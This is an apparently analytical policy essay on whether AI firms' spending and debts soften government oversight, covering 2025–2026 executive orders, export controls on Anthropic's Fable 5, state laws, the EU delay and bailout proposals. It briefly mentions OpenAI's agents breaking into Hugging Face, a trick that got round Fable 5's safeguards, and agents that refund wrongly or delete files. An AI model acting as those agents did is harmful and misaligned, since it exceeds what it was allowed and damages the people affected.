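In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework for controlling the speed of AI development. Axios reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that they said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

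Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

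Many of the people involved seem sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought his company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making much more capable systems safe. The petition's signatories at Google and Meta work for companies that can afford to keep competing, so relief from debt cannot explain their support. Many employees own shares or options, which might lose value in a slowdown.

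The less flattering reading is that labs would profit from a slowdown. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, OpenAI made a gross profit of about $110 million a week while GPT-5 was its leading model. If a rule binding every lab had kept GPT-5 in that position for another 60 to 90 days, the extra time would have been worth roughly $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion to OpenAI at that rate. OpenAI could also have put off some of the cost of developing its next model. A lab that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them could use them to serve paying customers during the delay. An agreed delay would therefore lengthen the payback window that Dean Ball described.

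David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Large labs could afford evaluators and assessments more easily than small ones. But parts of the plan would also hurt Anthropic, because outside testing could delay its products and the government could block its training. A company that wanted only more time to recoup its investment would have asked for just the wait.

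A company that hurries only because of its rivals should welcome a delay that binds everyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly say they do. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who has pushed for AI regulation, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Audits would apply to OpenAI's competitors too, so fear of rivals is a poor explanation for opposing them. OpenAI may have preferred one national rule to many state ones, or objected to details of the bills. It may also have wanted to avoid delays that would cost it money whatever its competitors did. Its stated support for an international body has not restricted it, because that body does not exist yet.

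## Where governments loosened oversight and where they tightened it

If fear for the AI buildout makes officials lenient, governments should have relaxed their oversight of AI companies as spending grew. The American record since late 2025 only partly fits this. The Trump administration first tried to stop the states from regulating AI, then six months later forced Anthropic to switch off its best model. Officials usually explained their actions, sometimes citing money.

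### Sacks's warning and OpenAI's backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for AI infrastructure, covering some of the losses if the investments failed. She cited AI's importance to the economy and the need to stay ahead of China. She withdrew the idea after a public outcry, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group. Altman then said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout, because if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

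Weeks later Sacks posted that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote. "We can't afford to go backwards." Estimates that high generally count imported chips as if Americans had made them, but Sacks's belief is what matters here. No other official has so plainly expressed the fear described in the second step of the claim about governments. His post doesn't contradict his refusal of a bailout, since a government can let OpenAI fail and still want other companies to keep building. Sacks had also come to the White House from venture capital, an industry that profits when AI companies rise in value.

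The government was already helping companies to build. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to offer large data-centre projects financial support and sites on federal land. In November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. The next month the Environmental Protection Agency set up a group to advise companies on data-centre permits, according to *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Dentons. These measures don't affect how anyone tests AI agents, but they mean the government could lose money if demand for AI disappoints.

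### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too onerous and to withhold part of a federal broadband fund from states that had them. He also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override state ones.

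Trump's main reasons were that America is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that 50 different sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. He mentioned money only once, when he boasted that his earlier deregulation had brought "trillions of dollars of investments", and he did not warn that state laws might destroy that investment. His concern for start-ups was not about protecting sunk investment either, since they have no buildout to protect.

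Sacks's fear may still have shaped the order, because he had posted his warning only weeks before and the order gave his office a part in choosing which state laws to challenge and in drafting the national one. But in the same order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data centres, apart from general reforms to permits. If officials had mainly feared that construction would stop, they should have tried hardest to override those laws. The provision may, however, reflect what Congress would accept more than what the White House wanted. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the administration delayed the order after an early draft leaked and many in Congress objected, including Republicans. The draft had contained no such limits.

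The threat did not deter New York's governor, who signed a law on frontier AI later that month.

### How a 90-day review became 30

The administration's attitude shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find security flaws. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the FDA's for new medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes resistance from the technology industry and from other parts of the White House. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House was ready to sign a milder order and had invited AI executives to attend, but abruptly postponed the signing.

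Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The signed order lets the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Trump's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models need this attention. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in that part of it authorises a compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not have created one by order unless a law gave him the authority.

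The shortened review is the best evidence that commercial interests have weakened federal oversight of AI. The industry asked for less delay and got it cut by two-thirds. Trump opened the order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and credited his deregulation with technological growth and investment in AI. If Dean Ball is right about the payback window, this kind of lobbying is to be expected, since a lab that earns most of a model's profit in a few months would fight hard over 60 days. Race pressure would also lead to such lobbying. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that joined could lose time to one that stayed out, so even a developer with no debts would want a short review.

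The order still added oversight where there had been none. Thirty days is also several times longer than the week or less that some of OpenAI's testers had for the model o3.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), which relies on unnamed officials, reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get round the model's safeguards. Officials had asked Amazon for its opinion. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so the problem Jassy reported could cost his own company money.

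The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and the next day officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei spoke to them in three calls. He thought they had misunderstood a narrow trick that did not unlock the model's hacking abilities in general. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, were not convinced.

That evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. The letter covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Fable 5 and a less restricted related model, Mythos 5, for everybody. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law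 firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without any trick. It wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whether the dangerous ability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had tested others against the same standard. They also worried about the precedent for investors and for American competitiveness, but they asked for clear criteria rather than leniency.

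On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic had to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious use. The department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments.

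### Whether the cost of the ban helped to end it

No official cited the cost to Anthropic as a reason for lifting the controls. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, a Fox Business report. When the first step was announced, a Commerce spokesman said the department wanted America to remain "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security.

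The loss was probably modest. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $127 million a day, so 19 days without any revenue would have cost $2.4 billion. The actual loss must be much lower because customers could still use its older models.

But the larger threat was to Anthropic's share sale, which the company had filed for 11 days before the letter arrived. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might turn off its models at any time, could have spoiled the sale. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to make concessions. It promised to show future models to the government before release and to assign teams of its own staff to the government's concerns. In this case, the need for investors'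 money made a company more compliant with its regulator.

It is harder to tell whether the money also made the regulator more lenient. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. If the company greatly strengthened the safeguards in those weeks, the official explanation is enough to account for the decision. If it changed little, officials probably relented for another reason, perhaps because they no longer believed in the danger or because the ban had become embarrassing.

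The motive for the ban is also disputed. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the letter might have been partly a punishment. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He conceded that other departments had not reviewed the letter but said they did not need to. The best evidence against a punitive motive is that the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had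 no such quarrel, to limit its next model.

### A licensing system in all but name

OpenAI agreed, and at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A voluntary order and one compulsory letter had together given the White House considerable control over who could use new models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, argued that the June order had really set up an involuntary licensing system. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

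The administration finished the framework by October but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) complains that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether companies that follow it may share their models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

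The claim about governments is very hard to test because the rules are unpublished. An official could pass a weak model because its developer owed hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody outside would know. The public learned how the Justice Department had decided HSBC's case only because a congressional committee obtained Treasury emails more than three years later. The framework also puts commercial and safety questions close together. BGR reports that one of the two notable changes between the May draft and the signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted, and the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business.

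In September, as AI companies' own leaders called for a slower race, Bessent rejected the idea. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese would not, and if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. Three months earlier he had been among those pressing Amodei to withdraw Fable 5. He would stop one company's model but not the whole industry, the reverse of how prosecutors and bank regulators had treated HSBC. Concern about either China or the economy could explain the difference. Withdrawing one model leaves the other American labs running, and losing Fable 5 could not have stopped the buildout, while a general pause might have. His argument about China does not depend on money already spent on data centres, but it is also the argument that a Treasury secretary worried about share prices would find easiest to make in public.

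### State laws and a lawsuit

Three large states went further than the federal government in regulating AI developers, though cautiously. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois also requires yearly audits by independent firms, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

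None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it releases a model, so none delays revenue much. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which OpenAI took in every 21 minutes at its February rate. States have tightened oversight where it costs the industry little. Officials might do this because they want more safety without frightening investors, or because they know little about the technology and want information first.

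California's budget depends so heavily on taxing gains from technology shares that, if financial dependence produced leniency, it should be the most lenient state. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024 and presented the one he later signed as compatible with a thriving AI industry. His office has also promoted what a Fox Business headline called a "partnership" with Anthropic, which gives state agencies Claude at half price. Yet on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). OpenAI is based in the state and had a share sale pending that would produce a great deal of taxable income there.

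One explanation is that different officials are responsible for the two problems. California's attorney general, who normally brings such cases, is elected separately from the governor, who has to propose a balanced budget. Fear of losing tax revenue should have less influence where the official who can sue does not have to balance the budget. The claim about governments assumes that all officials share that fear.

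### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a general legal standard of reliability. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers, must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

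The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and that simpler rules would make European firms more competitive. Growth was therefore among its reasons, but sunk investment is a poor explanation because Europe has built far less AI infrastructure than the United States. As Lindblom would have predicted, European officials were worried about investment that had not arrived, and a government can feel that worry most when it has little existing investment to lose.

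The postponement bears directly on the claim because the delayed rules cover ordinary failures in everyday use. Whatever the reason for the delay, a company may now sell an unreliable hiring system in Europe for 16 months longer without meeting the Act's standard. The same amendment tightened one rule by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

### The Nvidia scandal as a test

In David Vogel's theory, business gains influence when the economy looks fragile, so the claim about governments needs testing in a bad month for AI shares, such as November 2026. A scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wiped $500 billion off the sector's value in six days that month, according to Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026).

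On 16 November, with shares still well below their October level, the Commerce Department tightened export controls on AI chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes this as the first policy response to the scandal. The department used an interim final rule, which can take effect before public comment. Officials who feared falling AI shares most would have waited, or at least consulted for longer.

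The test is weaker than it looks. If consumers spend 2.6 cents less for each dollar lost, a $500 billion fall would cut their spending by $13 billion a year, or about 0.04% of GDP, which is too little to worry officials. The rule also hurts the buildout less than it hurts Nvidia, because chips were scarce for much of 2026 and a chip that Nvidia cannot sell abroad may go to an American data centre instead. Officials who wanted to protect American AI companies could therefore have supported the rule. Ignoring a scandal about exports would also have looked like protecting Huang.

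The Commerce Department had been less active before the scandal. As of July 2026, its export-control bureau had not added anyone to its blacklist of foreign companies since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count cited by S&P Global. At the same time, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The gap is more likely due to the trade truce that Washington and Beijing reached in late October 2025 than to concern for AI investment.

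### Bailouts, open and hidden

The legal scholar Cheryl Block divides bailouts into overt ones, such as buying a company's shares or guaranteeing its loans, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal duties. The Open Markets Institute uses this distinction in its case against rescuing AI companies. If a government excused a struggling developer from a safety test, or shielded it from lawsuits over what its agents had done, the developer would receive something worth money without a payment appearing in any budget. A covert bailout is also easier to arrange, because Congress might have to vote on a loan, but an inspection can be skipped without a vote.

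According to the institute, politicians usually justify a bailout by saying that the company is too important to lose and deserves help, either because it is basically sound or because an outside shock caused its troubles. Friar had made the argument about importance. The institute replies that AI is not vital to the economy and that one technology company's failure would not spread to others as a bank's does. The second point is stronger than the first, though the Bank of England has found the industry's debts more entangled than that comparison suggests. Much of the institute's case also rests on the view that AI companies have no idea how to make a profit, but Anthropic has since reported an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026.

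Schiff wants Congress to promise now that it will never rescue the industry. He thinks billionaire investors may be counting on a rescue like the one in 2008. He says investors should bear the risks themselves, including the risk that courts will hold AI companies liable for damage their agents do. Investors who believed such a promise would have a reason to ask how well those agents work. But they may doubt it, because the promise is easier to make before a crash than to keep after one, and one senator cannot bind a later Congress. Schiff recalls that the officials who asked Congress for the 2008 bailout had earlier assured it that the trouble was contained.

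### The government as shareholder

Some proposals would have the public own failing AI labs rather than bail them out. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, that if investors abandon the two labs, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their computers like a public utility. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. They think the labs' founders meant well but investors' demands corrupted the companies, so removing the investors would remove the pressure. Public ownership has its own weaknesses, though, since the Hungarian managers Kornai studied had no private shareholders to please and were still careless with money.

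Trump has shown interest in a smaller step, having the government buy shares in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, reports on the idea and objects that it would concentrate too much power in Washington. The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

Owning shares in an AI lab could compromise a regulator. In the worked example of the lab with little left to lose, releasing an agent early was worth $640 million more to the lab's owners than waiting, but lenders, customers and victims expected to lose $840 million more. A government with a tenth of the shares would gain $64 million from the early release. If it counted its citizens' losses of $840 million, it would insist on waiting, even if it owned the whole company. The danger comes from an official who is responsible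 for the investment but not for those losses.

It matters which office holds the government's shares in AI companies. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Even after the split, the NRC took the owner's finances into account at the Davis-Besse plant. But a department that examined new models while holding shares in the companies that made them would have a reason to be lenient that the NRC never had.

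Under a guarantee like the one Friar suggested, the government would lose money if the lab collapsed but would not share in its profits, so it would have less reason to gamble on an early release. It could still demand savings, as the nervous creditors did before injuries at work increased.

### Counting the reasons

The table lists the main acts and statements that bear on oversight, with the reasons officials gave.

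| Date | What officials did | Effect on oversight | Main stated reason | Did they mention growth or investment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Looser | Race with adversaries, conflicting rules | Yes, as an achievement of deregulation |
| 2025 to 2027 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Tighter | Public safety | In California, as something the law would not harm |
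| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on voluntary review | Slightly tighter | Cyber threats | Yes, as an achievement of deregulation |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter | National security | No |
| 30 June 2026 | Withdrawal of those controls | Looser | Lower risk after Anthropic's promises | No |
| July 2026 | EU delay to high-risk duties | Looser | Late technical standards, cost to business | Yes |
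| September 2026 | Bessent's rejection of a pause | None | China would not pause | No |
| 16 November 2026 | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Tighter | Inadequate safeguards | No |
| 16 November 2026 | New rule on AI chip exports | Tighter | A loophole in existing controls | No |

Officials mentioned growth or investment in two of the three acts that loosened oversight and in two of the five that tightened it. The difference means little with so few cases. Politicians also praise growth whatever the policy, so mentions of it barely help distinguish the two kinds of act.

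The stated reasons probably understate the role of money. Friar had to retract her remark within days, which showed the industry how unpopular it is to ask for help on financial grounds. A Treasury secretary who said the economy could not survive a safety rule might cause the crash he feared. Competition with China is a much safer reason to give, and it can be both sincere and convenient.

Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025, within days of taking office and before most of the spending, so his preference for light regulation cannot have come from fear of losing money already spent. Since then, the four largest builders' yearly spending has risen by hundreds of billions of dollars, and federal control over new models has become tighter. The change followed the discovery that Mythos could break into widely used software, much as Parliament's brake law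 followed the Armagh collision.

Federal officials aimed the new controls at models that might help a hacker or a foreign army. Neither Trump's June order nor the export controls on Fable 5 would stop a company from selling an agent that refunds the wrong amount or deletes a customer's files.
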